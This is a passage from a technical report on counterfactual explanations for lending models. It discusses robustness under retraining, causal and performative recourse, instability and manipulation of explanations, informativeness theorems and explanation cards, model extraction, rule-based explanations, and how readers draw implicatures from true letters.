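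$$\Pr\bigl(M(x)<R(x)-\epsilon\bigr)\le e^{-kq^2/8},\qquad\text{where } q=\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma(\gamma+\gamma_m)}.$$

The experiments use a margin of 0.1 and set both limits to 2, so $q$ is 0.25 and the probability of falling short is at most 0.04%. A counterfactual with a strict score of 0.6 would almost certainly keep an output of at least 0.5, which is enough for approval.

A strict score of 0.6 is difficult to reach. HELOC has 23 features, so the random points lie about 0.47 away from the counterfactual on average. With $\gamma=2$, the score subtracts about 0.95 from outputs that can't exceed 1, so no counterfactual can score much more than 0.05. The theorem is still correct, but its guarantee is not useful here. In practice $\gamma$ is often unknown, so the method uses the relaxed score, which the theorem does not cover. The good results in the table are therefore experimental evidence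 that the method works, and the theorem does not guarantee them.

The theorem also assumes that the outputs of retrained models average to the original model's output at every input. A quirk that most retrained models lose violates this assumption, but the relaxed score still detects the quirk. For a model that only outputs 1 or 0, the score at an approved input is the share of neighbours the model approves minus the share it refuses. If these neighbours are random points that vary by about €2,000 in income and savings, the invented applicant's counterfactual at an income of 36 scores −0.74.

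An income of 45 scores 0, and savings of 20 score −0.5, because approval on savings also requires an income of at least 30 and she has exactly 30. The score therefore ranks the savings letter below the letter about an income of 45, although only the savings letter remained valid. It measures how exposed a counterfactual is to shifts in general and cannot predict which threshold the next batch of data will move.

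No score can protect an applicant against a lender that wants to withdraw its advice. Hamman and colleagues prove that, for any counterfactual, someone can design a model that is almost identical to the original but rejects that one input. Later work has mostly extended protection against accidental changes. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) derives a similar guarantee for a broader class of changes. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) apply other optimisation techniques to the problem.

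### When acting on one feature changes another

Advice can also fail because the applicant's circumstances change. The linear score in the comparison with adversarial examples was three times income plus four times savings minus 160, with approval at 0. The applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5 scores −50. If only her income changes, she needs another 16.7 to be approved.

But income affects savings. If she saves €500 of every extra €1,000 she earns, each extra €1,000 of income adds five points to her score instead of three, and a rise of €10,000 is enough. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city and her savings fall by €200 for every extra €1,000 of income, each €1,000 adds only 2.2 points, and she needs a rise of €22,700. The counterfactual is true of the model in both cases, but it describes somebody with a higher income and savings of €5,000, and her savings will have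 changed with her income.

Karimi and others developed causal recourse to deal with this. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) defines it as recommending the easiest action that will probably lead to approval once the action has affected other features. This requires a causal model of how the features influence one another, which a lender cannot get from its predictive model. Causal recourse also doesn't solve the retraining problem. Rawal and colleagues had a causal model for the German credit data, and when they retrained on the corrected version of the data, none of the causal recommendations failed for logistic regression, but 96% failed for random forests.

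An applicant's data can also change for reasons unrelated to her actions. In *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, Virgolin and Fracaros (2022) study unfavorable changes of this kind while keeping the model fixed, as when an anti-inflammatory drug raises the blood pressure of a patient who is trying to lower it. They distinguish the features a counterfactual changes from those it keeps the same. An applicant who aims for savings of 20 but reaches only 18 can keep saving. If her income falls from 30 to 29 in the meantime, the extra savings won't help until she restores it, and the letter gave her no reason to watch her income.

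In Virgolin and Fracaros's experiments on five datasets, such setbacks often made the advice much harder to follow, and sometimes impossible. Searching for robust counterfactuals considerably reduced the extra effort, and protecting the features people meant to change was easier than protecting the rest. But they assume that features vary independently, so their analysis leaves out the link between income and savings.

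### Advice that changes the next model

So far the retraining has happened for reasons unrelated to the advice, but if thousands of applicants follow similar letters, their new data becomes part of the next training set. König and colleagues illustrate this with a company that screens applicants for software jobs. Its model has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree in software engineering or a lot of activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so a counterfactual could recommend either.

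The degree teaches people to program, so it is a cause of being qualified. GitHub activity is an effect, since good programmers tend to post code. Applicants can also fake it with tools that post automatically. Once many of them do so, activity no longer distinguishes good programmers from bad ones, and a retrained model will stop using it. Applicants who followed the company's advice are then rejected again.

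König and colleagues simulated this in five artificial settings and in a model of college admissions fitted to real data. In the admissions setting, the acceptance rate among people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% after retraining. It did not fall in any setting for people who had followed "improvement-focused" recourse, which recommends the easiest action likely to make a person actually qualified. Each setting had one cause and one effect, and König and colleagues deliberately made the effect easier to change. The simulations therefore show how severe the problem can be when faking is easy, but they don't measure how often it occurs.

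Even applicants who honestly improve can be rejected once the model is retrained. In another of their examples, 55% of the applicants with a degree are qualified. The company rejects only applicants who have neither a degree nor much independence as programmers, and if these applicants get a degree, only 18% of them are qualified. When they make up a fifth of the new training data, the qualified share among everybody with a degree falls to about 43%. A model that accepts people who are more likely than not to be qualified would then reject everybody with a degree, including those who had one from the start.

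König and colleagues advise decision makers to recommend only actions that can improve a person's qualification, and not to rely on standard counterfactuals for recommendations. This is a serious objection to counterfactuals as advice, but it doesn't make them worse descriptions of the model that screened the first applicants, which did reward GitHub activity.

### Similar applicants, different counterfactuals

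Counterfactuals can be unstable even if neither the model nor the applicant changes over time. Suppose two people apply to the original invented lender, both with an income of 38 and in postcode group 0. One has savings of 12.9 and the other 13.1. The nearest approval for the first is an income of 45, a change of 7. For the second it is savings of 20, a change of 6.9. A €200 difference in savings therefore changes the advice from earning more to saving more.

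A lender might want to smooth this over by recommending a bit of both to people in the middle. But somebody with savings of 13 who raised her income and her savings by 3.5 each would reach 41.5 and 16.5, and the model would refuse her. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that this conflict is general. They treat an explanation as a direction in which the applicant should move, and ask for two properties:

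- whenever she can reach a good enough outcome within her means, the direction leads to one;
- the direction changes continuously, so that it doesn't jump between applicants who are almost identical.

For any reasonable standard for a good enough outcome, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method has both properties. The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Some applicants can succeed only by lowering it, others only by raising it, and those in between can do either. The advice has to switch from "lower" to "raise" somewhere in between. If it changes continuously, it must pass through "change nothing", which doesn't help an applicant who could have succeeded by moving in either direction.

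Nearest counterfactuals have the first property but not the second. In Fokkema and colleagues' example, the model approves everyone outside a circle. Two people just on either side of the centre get opposite advice, and for someone exactly at the centre every direction is equally good. The problem disappears if the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. Linear models meet this condition, but the invented lender's model doesn't, because it approves an income of 45 with savings of 5 and an income of 30 with savings of 20 but refuses the point halfway between them.

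Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should take priority over continuity. This seems right, since advice that doesn't change the decision is useless to applicants, even if similar applicants get similar advice. They also suggest giving people a set of options instead of one. Both applicants above could then receive the income and savings options, with only slightly different amounts.

Instability can also be deliberate. Slack, Hilgard, Lakkaraju and Singh (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models so that tiny changes to an input lead to very different counterfactuals. A dishonest lender could use such a model to advise some applicants to make large changes while hiding smaller ones that would also get them approved.

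An exact search limits this trick. If two applicants differ by a total of 0.2, the distances to their nearest approvals can differ by at most 0.2, even if the suggested change switches from income to savings, because each could first move to the other's position and then follow the other's route. So if a tiny edit to an application form produces a much nearer counterfactual, the first search missed a nearer one, and the lender was wrong if it presented the first answer as the nearest. An applicant who can submit several forms could discover this without seeing the model.

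### Which model the letter explains

The main reply to the findings on retraining is that a counterfactual remains true of the model it came from. If the lender's March model approved an income of 36, no model trained in June can make that false. The minimality claim, that no smaller change would have been enough, also remains true of the March model if it was true in March. For the applicant who started with an income of 30 and savings of 5, the nearest approval after retraining is at savings of 20, a distance of 15 instead of 6, but that is a fact about the June model.

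The reply works if the purpose is to explain or contest a decision the lender has already made. The March model refused her, so that is the model to explain. A search for robust counterfactuals could get in the way, because it would pass over the quirk, which was part of the model that decided her case. The lender needs to keep a copy of the old model, though, or nobody will be able to check the explanation.

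But an applicant who asks why she was refused may not care about one particular set of weights. Suppose the lender trains 100 networks on the same data with different random seeds, and 40 of them would have approved her unchanged application. "Your income was too low" can still be a correct reason for the decision of the network the lender happened to use, but it is an incomplete account of how the training procedure led to her refusal, which also depended on the seed. No counterfactual about her income or savings can reveal this dependence, because the search changes only her data and holds the model fixed.

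The lender could make and test a separate claim about the procedure, such as "of 100 networks trained on our data, 98 would have approved you with an income of 50". Black and colleagues' experiments measure this kind of frequency. Checking such a claim takes more computation than a single query, and the claim covers only the sources of variation that the lender included. Even if all 100 networks approve, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, and next year's data may differ in ways that changing the seed would not reproduce.

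Multiplicity also raises the question of why the lender chose this model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that accuracy alone cannot justify the choice when many models are about equally accurate. They see this as an opportunity to pick the fairest model, or the easiest to understand, without losing accuracy. This supports Rudin's preference for simple models when an equally accurate simple one exists. A counterfactual explains what the chosen model does but does not show whether the lender should have chosen it.

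Retraining cannot falsify a neighbourhood claim about the old model either, although a single counterfactual never established one in the first place.

Only the advice claim, that the applicant will get the loan if she makes the change, fails outright. A robust search can make the claim more likely to hold, but the recommended change will be larger. The lender can also make the claim true by promising to approve anyone who follows the letter's recommendation within, say, six months, whatever the model in use by then outputs. Rawal and colleagues consider it critical that lenders can honour the recourse they issue. Such a promise would give the lender a reason to look for quirks in the model before sending the letter, because it would have to lend to an applicant with an income of 36 even after the retrained model had begun rejecting such applicants.

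## How much counterfactuals reveal about the whole model

An applicant who receives one counterfactual learns the model's decision on one changed version of her application. She can infer more about its other decisions if she already knows a lot about the model, and in the best case she can infer all of them.

### One letter about a linear model

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features with a linear function $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where the weights are $w=(2,1)$ and the intercept $b$ is −10. It approves scores of 0 or more. An applicant with the values (2, 3) scores 4 + 3 − 10 = −3, so she needs a change $v$ that adds 3 to her score, which means that $w\cdot v=3$. For a change of a given length, $w\cdot v$ is largest when $v$ points in the same direction as $w$, so the shortest sufficient change follows the formula from the comparison with adversarial examples:

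$$v=-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w=\frac{3}{5}\,(2,1)=(1.2,\ 0.6).$$

This takes her to (3.2, 3.6), the nearest point on the decision boundary by ordinary straight-line distance.

Now suppose that she doesn't know the weights, and the lender tells her only that (3.2, 3.6) is the nearest approval. If she knows that the score is linear, she knows that the boundary is a straight line, and it must meet her shortest route at a right angle. Every point $(z_1,z_2)$ on the boundary therefore satisfies

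$$1.2\,(z_1-3.2)+0.6\,(z_2-3.6)=0,\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad 2z_1+z_2=10.$$

The lender refused her, so the refusals lie on her side of this line and the approvals on the other. She can now predict the lender's decision for anybody. She can't recover the scale of the scores, because weights of (4, 2) and an intercept of −20 would give the same decisions. If the lender also told her that she scored −3, she could work out the scale.

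Counterfactuals that change few features are easier to read, but they reveal less about the model. A lender that prefers to change only one feature would send her (3.5, 3) instead, and she couldn't work out the second weight from that point. For any second weight $c$, an intercept of $-7-3c$ gives her the same score of −3 and puts (3.5, 3) on the boundary. If she knows that no smaller change to a single feature would have been enough, she can conclude that $c$ lies between −2 and 2. The second feature might help her as much as the first, make no difference, or count against her equally. A second letter with the point (2, 6) would determine $c$, since two points determine a line, but a linear model with 20 features would generally take 20 such points.

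The applicant's reasoning also requires an exact search. Wachter's search with squared distance and $\lambda=1$ would stop at (3, 3.5), which is in the right direction but short of the boundary. She would then infer the line $2z_1+z_2=9.5$ and expect the lender to approve some people it refuses. She also needs to know how the lender measured distance, because rescaling a feature changes the direction of the shortest route.

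Above all, she needs to know that the model is linear. A lender with a nonlinear model could refuse everybody within a distance of about 1.34 of her and approve everybody else. The point (3.2, 3.6) would still be a nearest approved point, but this lender would approve an applicant at (0, 0), whom the linear lender refuses. Besides, a lender with a linear model of two features could publish the weights, so nobody would need a counterfactual to learn the whole model.

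### When the model could be almost anything

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, build this dependence on prior knowledge into their definition of a useful explanation. They conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every case must already be simple. Their definition starts from the set of all functions the model could be, given what the recipient knows. This might be every decision tree with at most three levels, or every continuous function. The prediction narrows this set to the functions that give the same output for the applicant. The explanation may narrow it further, to the functions for which the explanation is also correct.

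Removing a few odd functions is not enough. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it makes the remaining set less complex. They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit pure noise:

1. Draw $n$ random inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$.
2. Toss a coin for each input to give it a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1.
3. Find the function $g$ in the set whose outputs match these labels best.
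4. Average the quality of the match over many repetitions.

The result is the Rademacher complexity,

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i).$$

When outputs range from −1 to 1, a set of functions scores 1 if it contains a perfect match for every pattern of labels. A set with only one function scores 0, because a fixed function matches random labels no better than chance.

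This definition accounts for explanations that are faithful to a model but reveal nothing about it, which definitions of faithfulness can miss. For example, "We refused you because the model's output was a refusal" is perfectly faithful, but it rules out no functions that the model might be computing.

Whether a counterfactual is informative depends on what the lender guarantees. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual weak if it is just some input with the other output, and strong if it is the nearest such input. They prove that weak counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any continuous function, any differentiable function, or a decision tree of any depth. This is because functions this flexible can fit any labels on $n$ random inputs and one more point, so requiring them to approve the counterfactual input doesn't make them any worse at fitting random labels.

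With simpler models, fitting the extra point restricts how the model can label other points, so the explanation is informative. For example, a decision tree with two levels of questions has at most four leaves, which assign the outputs. One leaf must produce the applicant's refusal and another the counterfactual's outcome, so only two remain for fitting other points, instead of three. Some patterns of three labels that such a tree could fit before the explanation are now impossible.

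A limit on how fast the score can change has a similar effect. Suppose the lender approves positive scores, the counterfactual scores 0.3, and the score can change by at most 0.1 for each €1,000 of total change in income and savings. The lender must then approve everybody less than €3,000 away from the counterfactual. The recipient can work this out only if they know the counterfactual's score, because an approved counterfactual might score only just above zero.

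Strong counterfactuals are informative even for the most flexible of these classes because, as Dasgupta and colleagues had pointed out, they imply that every input closer to the applicant would also be refused. Günther and colleagues add that no practical implementation guarantees a strong counterfactual. They overlook exact searches such as MACE, although Karimi and colleagues ran MACE only on small networks.

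The paper concludes that for complex models, common local explanations provide no "tangible information whatsoever" about the decision function. This is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. By the same proof, a million of the lender's past decisions would be uninformative about an arbitrary continuous function, since such a function can fit a million extra points too. Yet machine learning can generalise from past decisions because the functions people want to learn are not arbitrary. The theorem shows that a letter doesn't logically settle anything about other applicants, but the letter could still give evidence about them.

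The definition also doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals, which Günther and colleagues acknowledge as the obvious next problem. A tree with ten levels can have 1,024 leaves, and a counterfactual that uses up only one of them counts as informative. But the applicant who learns that the lender would have approved her with savings of 20 may care a great deal about that, even if it counts as uninformative.

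Günther and colleagues anticipate the reply that a local explanation is only about one decision. They answer that explanation methods are hard to judge if every explanation stands alone, and that the methods probe the model at other inputs. This is a good reason to evaluate methods across many cases, but whether the model approves the applicant at savings of 20 doesn't depend on how it treats anyone else.

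### Stating how far a counterfactual extends

A lender can make a weak counterfactual informative by adding a checked statement about the inputs around it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that explanation providers include such a statement on a card written for the recipient.

They start with what an applicant is likely to take for granted. A 32-year-old earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan relies on two assumptions, and she may well make a third:

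- **Monotonicity:** a balance above $14,000, or a higher income, would not spoil the approval.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the approval would survive changes in her other features, such as being two years older.
- **Stability around the input:** similar people, say those aged 30 to 35 who earn between $45,000 and $55,000, would also get the loan after adding about $10,000.

These are versions of what this report has called the neighbourhood claim, and the bank's letter guarantees none of them.

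The formal definitions use boxes, which set a range for every feature. A counterfactual is stable if the model approves every input in some box around it. It is stable around the input if the model refuses everybody in some box around the applicant but would approve them all after the same change. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if and only if it has at least one of these kinds of stability. To show that either kind is enough, they consider random inputs inside the box, all labeled as refusals. No function that agrees with the card can fit those labels, but other functions can.

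Monotonicity alone is not enough for a counterfactual to reveal much about the whole model. "Any income of 45 or more would have been enough" covers only applicants who match this one in everything except income. They form a line in the space of inputs, and a line has no volume, so random inputs almost never land on it. The applicant would still find the statement useful, because it rules out anything like the invented lender's quirk above 45.

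Read literally, the first theorem almost never applies. Its formal version assumes a continuous score, and a continuous score that is above the threshold at some point stays above it in some box around that point, however small. Every counterfactual that clears the threshold is therefore stable. The proof actually shows that a counterfactual is uninformative if the lender doesn't say how large the box is, because it might be less than a cent wide. But a stated box that small would count as informative. Günther and colleagues accept that most people would consider a tiny region useless, and reply that the card would at least show how tiny it is.

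For the original invented lender, this is the main benefit. A card for the counterfactual with an income of 36 would have to show that approval holds only for incomes between 36 and 37 and savings of at most 6. The applicant would see that she should not aim for 36, and an engineer would see that something is wrong. A card for an income of 45 could show that any income from 45 upwards is enough, whatever her savings and postcode. It could also show that the same rise of 15 would work for everyone in postcode group 0 with an income from 30 to just under 36 and savings below 20.

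Günther and colleagues made a real card from German credit data. The model, a decision tree, refused an applicant who had no savings, and the counterfactual was to open a savings account and put more than 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card:

- the approval holds as long as savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account;
- housing and other loans make no difference;
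- changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision;
- similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, get the same refusal and the same advice.

A bare counterfactual leaves out conditions like the one about the checking account. Somebody who opens a savings account might easily open a checking account at the same time and lose the guarantee. A second card, for a model that predicts income, suggests getting a master's degree and working 32 hours a week, but guarantees the result only if the person doesn't go on to a doctorate.

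A decision tree makes these regions easy to compute. Each leaf is a box in which everybody gets the same output, so the leaf that contains the counterfactual gives the region of stability. To find the region around the applicant, the program moves this box back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps with the applicant's own leaf. Günther and colleagues did not produce counterfactual cards for neural networks, where certifying a whole box would take a solver or something similar. They also leave testing whether the cards prevent misunderstandings to future work.

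Realistic models do not fully meet the assumptions of the proofs. The theorems allow the model to be any continuous function, but a trained network with fixed weights has some limit on how steeply its score can rise, and a tree isn't continuous (though the same arguments work for trees, because their leaves are boxes). The proofs also assume that an exact application has no chance of recurring, which is false if all features are categorical. With three yes-or-no features, there are only eight possible applications, and one counterfactual reveals the model's decision on one of them. Even incomes are recorded in whole euros or cents, so an exact application has a tiny chance of recurring, and a weak counterfactual would technically be very slightly informative.

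These failures matter less than they seem to, because an applicant can use a limit on the lender's model, such as a steepness limit, only if the lender tells her what it is. The theorems are best understood as describing what she can safely conclude from the letter alone. In the 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues found it hard to imagine that local explanations in their current form could be appropriate for audits or high-risk uses of AI. In the later paper, they argue that cards could help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, which entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems to clear and meaningful explanations.

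### Copying a model from its counterfactuals

If one weak counterfactual is uninformative about an arbitrarily flexible model, so are a thousand, since the model could fit a thousand extra points as easily as one. Günther and colleagues use this argument to extend their negative results to sets of explanations. In practice, however, a thousand counterfactuals can be enough to copy a model well.

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained small neural networks on three datasets and then simulated an attacker trying to copy them. The attacker submits a person's data and receives the network's prediction and a counterfactual generated by DiCE. Each query provides one example from each side of the decision boundary. After a fixed number of queries, the attacker trains a new network on the inputs, the counterfactuals and their outputs. The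 table shows how often the copy agreed with the original on people who were in neither network's training data. The ranges cover attackers who did and didn't know the original's architecture, and counterfactuals generated with and without its training data.

| Dataset | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | Copy trained on predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 89% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
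| COMPAS | 87–89% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Taiwanese credit | 97% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The comparison in the last column probably makes the attack look more effective than it is. On the census and Taiwanese data, the copies trained on predictions alone predicted the true outcomes with 76% and 78% accuracy. Predicting the more common outcome for everybody would give roughly the same accuracy, so these copies may have learned very little. The 81% agreement on the census data is therefore close to the lowest sensible benchmark.

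The other results also depend on the attacker having realistic profiles to submit. When Aïvodji and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew only each feature's individual distribution, agreement on the census data after 1,000 queries was still about 93%. It fell to between 84% and 86% when the attacker submitted random combinations of values.

The experiments and the theorem are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Günther and colleagues allow the model to be any function in a very flexible class and ask what the explanations rule out. Someone who trains a copy assumes that the original behaves smoothly between the queried inputs, as another network trained on the same points would. For these networks, that assumption held for most people. It could fail badly for a model designed to behave strangely between those points, and the counterfactuals would not reveal the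 failure.

A copy that agrees with the original on 94% of people is also a surrogate model, so it has the approximation error that Rudin criticises. If the invented lender's quirk affects few people, a copy of that lender's model could agree with it on over 99% of people and still miss the quirk. The copies in these experiments were also neural networks, so the attacker now has a second black box. She can query this one as often as she likes, but she still has to find out how it works.

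The result is more worrying for lenders than for most applicants, who receive only one letter. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would protect trade secrets. That hope is reasonable for a single letter, but not for a service that answers anyone who submits a form. Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that monitoring would stop an attacker, because the queries can all look like ordinary applications and come from many accounts. Agreement also rose when DiCE returned three, five or seven counterfactuals per query. Sending applicants several options therefore helps a competitor copy the model, although it also makes it harder for the lender to hide an inconvenient option.

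### Other customers with the same values

Customers can also learn about a model by comparing their results with those of other customers. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) argue in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* that counterfactuals are poorly suited to this. In their example, a bank tells a customer to raise her income from 500 to 700 and reduce her open accounts from four to three. She then meets someone with an income of 500 and four accounts whom the bank approved. The two differ in other features, but she doesn't know which, and she feels that the bank has treated her unfairly. Similarly, an insurer tells Bob that he would have got life insurance if he didn't smoke, but his friend Charlie smokes and has a policy.

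Geng and colleagues prefer to explain the refusal with a rule, such as "everybody who smokes and has a blood pressure of 140 or more will be denied". Under criteria they take from Rudin and Shaposhnik, the rule must apply to the person who asked, should have few conditions, and must be globally consistent, meaning that the model refuses every possible input that meets the conditions. Charlie's policy would no longer puzzle Bob, because he could infer that Charlie's blood pressure is below 140.

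Rules and counterfactuals are closely connected. An approved input can never satisfy a globally consistent rule, since the model refuses everything that does. Every such rule must therefore include at least one condition that the counterfactual violates. Geng and colleagues call this duality and use it to build rules from a counterfactual search. For the original invented applicant, with an income of 30, savings of 5 and postcode group 0, it could go like this:

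1. With no conditions yet, the search finds an approval at an income of 45. Add the condition "income of at most 30", which excludes it.
2. Among applications that meet this condition, the search finds an approval at savings of 20. Add "savings of at most 5".
3. Among applications that meet both conditions, the search finds an approval in postcode group 1. Add "postcode group 0".
4. No approved application meets all three conditions, so stop.

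The lender can now tell her that it refuses everybody in postcode group 0 with an income of at most 30 and savings of at most 5. This answers part of the complaint about selective explanations. A lender that sends counterfactuals can write about savings and leave out the postcode. But because changing her postcode alone would have reversed this decision, every globally consistent rule that covers her has to mention it. The protection is weaker for a feature that matters only in combination with others. If she needed both a higher income and a different sex to get the loan, a rule could exclude that case by limiting income, without mentioning sex.

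A rule doesn't show the applicant what to change. Because Geng and colleagues set every limit at the applicant's own values, it also doesn't show her that the real threshold for savings is 20 and not just above 5. A rule can show at most that the model treats everyone who fits it alike. Geng and colleagues say that a rule also assures people that a decision is fair, but a lender can consistently discriminate against a postcode.

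Rules are also much harder to verify than counterfactuals. One query confirms an approval at savings of 20, but confirming the rule requires checking that no combination of values it covers leads to an approval. In a dataset of Yelp reviews with 34 features, a typical explanation involves ten. An exhaustive search for a counterfactual has to try the values of those ten features, while an exhaustive check of the rule has to try the values of the other 24.

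Existing methods therefore take shortcuts. One earlier method checks only the customers in the database, and 97.4% of its rules for the census data were not globally consistent. About 87% of the rules from Anchors also failed. Some of these rules may fail only for combinations of values that no real customer has, so they would still hold for everybody Bob could meet. Geng and colleagues' most careful method never failed on two datasets with decision trees. With neural networks, it failed for 1% of cases on a credit-risk dataset and for 23% of the 100 cases they tried on the Yelp data.

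These figures are only lower bounds, because Geng and colleagues tested the rules' consistency with the same counterfactual search that they used to build them. They counted a rule as consistent if the search found no approved input that met its conditions. But a heuristic search can miss an approval, just as it can miss a nearer counterfactual, so only an exact search would prove that a rule has no exceptions.

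A proven rule is informative in the sense of Günther and colleagues however flexible the model is, provided that the rule covers more than a negligible share of possible applicants. A rule with known exceptions, such as "We refuse 99% of the people who fit this description", is uninformative in this sense if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even though the rule would help someone predict the decision on the next applicant.

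### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

The complaint about Charlie is not that the insurer told Bob something false. The counterfactual concerns someone who has Bob's blood pressure and doesn't smoke. Charlie smokes and has a different blood pressure, so his policy doesn't affect whether the counterfactual is true. The insurer would have been wrong only if it had written that it refuses smokers. Bob may well have read the letter that way, but the fault then lies in the insurer's wording or Bob's reading, not in the model's output for the changed input.

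A surrogate fitted around Bob's data could predict the wrong output for Charlie, while a weak counterfactual makes no prediction about him. So the objection that counterfactuals say little about a model's overall logic is correct, but it supports only Rudin's complaint that explanations leave information out, not her claim that they must be wrong.

An explanation can cover more people and still be true. A proven rule, an exact nearest counterfactual and a card with a verified region each describe the model's behaviour at many inputs without approximating it, although the lender has more to check.

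The model's complexity limits how much such a statement can cover. No truthful card for the invented lender's quirk can cover an income range wider than €1,000, because the model refuses people on either side. If a model had thousands of such pockets, the lender could still send every applicant a true card, but many of the cards would apply to almost nobody else. To send cards that cover many people, the lender would need a model with fewer pockets, which is close to what Rudin recommends.

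## What readers infer from a true counterfactual

Bob could easily have taken his insurer's letter to mean that the company turns all smokers away, although the letter didn't say so. People routinely take more from a sentence than it states, and they are usually right to. If a colleague says that she has paid some of the invoices, her listener will assume that she hasn't paid all of them, although she could add "in fact, I've paid them all" without contradicting herself. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of inference a conversational implicature. Listeners draw it because they assume that a speaker is cooperating and giving as much relevant information as she can, so they would expect a colleague who had paid every invoice to say "all".

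Conditional sentences invite a similar inference. When a parent says "If you tidy your room, you can go to the cinema", the child assumes that she can't go if she leaves it untidy, although the parent has said only that tidying is enough. Linguists call this inference conditional perfection. A counterfactual explanation is also a conditional sentence, and it states only that a change would have been enough to alter the outcome.

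### How the savings letter misleads

The original invented applicant has an income of 30, savings of 5 and postcode group 0. Suppose the lender writes that she would have got the loan with savings of 20, which is true. She could reasonably think it through like this:

1. The lender is explaining its refusal, so it will mention whatever mattered most.
2. If some other change would also have been enough, the lender would have mentioned that too.
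3. It mentions only savings, so her savings were the only obstacle, or at least the main one.

Her conclusion is false, because the model would have approved her with the same finances if she had been in postcode group 1. The lender could add this fact to the letter without contradicting anything in it, which is the usual sign of an implicature. So a lender can mislead applicants about its model using only true statements.

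The template that Wachter and colleagues suggest makes the inference even more tempting. It begins "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000" and then gives the counterfactual. If a reason is simply something the decision depended on, "because your savings were 5,000" would be true of the invented applicant. The applicant's postcode would then be a reason too, though few readers would guess this.

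An applicant who distrusts the lender has less reason to assume that it is cooperating, just as people don't expect an advertisement to list a product's faults. But the lender presents the letter as an explanation, perhaps because the law requires one, and this encourages her to read it as one. Software may have picked savings because of a random seed, without anybody meaning to mislead her, so it is debatable whether the letter implicates anything in Grice's strict sense, which depends on a speaker's intentions. This makes little difference, because she will draw the same conclusion anyway and the lender can foresee it.

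Adding "other changes might also have been enough" to the explanation would keep her from inferring that savings were the only obstacle, but she still wouldn't learn about the postcode.

Giving a range instead of a single figure could be more misleading. The lender could truthfully write that savings of 20 or more are enough at her income, whatever her postcode, and she would probably infer that postcodes don't affect its decisions. The full explanation card that Günther and colleagues propose would correct this, because its description of similar refused applicants would have to be limited to postcode group 0.

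### What people learned in experiments

Someone who misreads a counterfactual can predict the model's decisions less accurately than someone who was given no explanation. If the applicant believes that savings alone decide the outcome, she will expect the lender to refuse somebody with an income of 50 and savings of 5, and to approve somebody with an income of 25 and savings of 25. The model does the opposite in both cases. A person with no explanation who assumed that a higher income helps would have predicted both decisions correctly.

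*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) found signs of such an effect in an experiment that compared four conditions: no explanation, a transparent explanation of how the algorithm works overall, Shapley values (the feature contributions that SHAP calculates), and a counterfactual. The experiment measured both what participants thought they had gained and how they did on tests.

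The transparent explanation and the Shapley values significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation. Counterfactuals also improved it, but not significantly. But counterfactuals may have made participants significantly worse at making predictions than those who had no explanation. The paper suggests that counterfactuals may weaken people's ability to generalise by drawing attention to the features they can act on. That would fit the savings example, but comparing four kinds of explanation doesn't isolate the cause. Explanations improved people's predictions in the earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, so any harm is not common to all explanations.

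Counterfactuals did better at helping people see what to do. All the explanations made participants feel more able to act, but only the transparent explanation and the counterfactual significantly improved their ability to act. Participants wrongly believed that Shapley values gave them something to act on. They also found the transparent explanation easier to understand than the Shapley values, but did better on the understanding tests with the Shapley values. Asking people whether an explanation helped them is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

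This is a reason for caution about *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), which offers seven questions for rating how far people can act on an explanation. Its studies covered credit scoring and employee turnover. In the credit scoring study, people rated directive explanations, which set out explicit steps, as more actionable than counterfactuals, and the paper attributes this to their clear and direct guidance. Counterfactuals may therefore be worse than directive explanations even as advice, although a high rating doesn't show that people would have taken the right steps.

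To test the implicature directly, researchers would give people a true counterfactual that leaves out a decisive feature, then ask whether that feature played any part in the decision. They would also have to vary the wording, since "because your savings were too low" and "one change that would have been enough" should lead to different answers.

### Advice that leaves out the main reason

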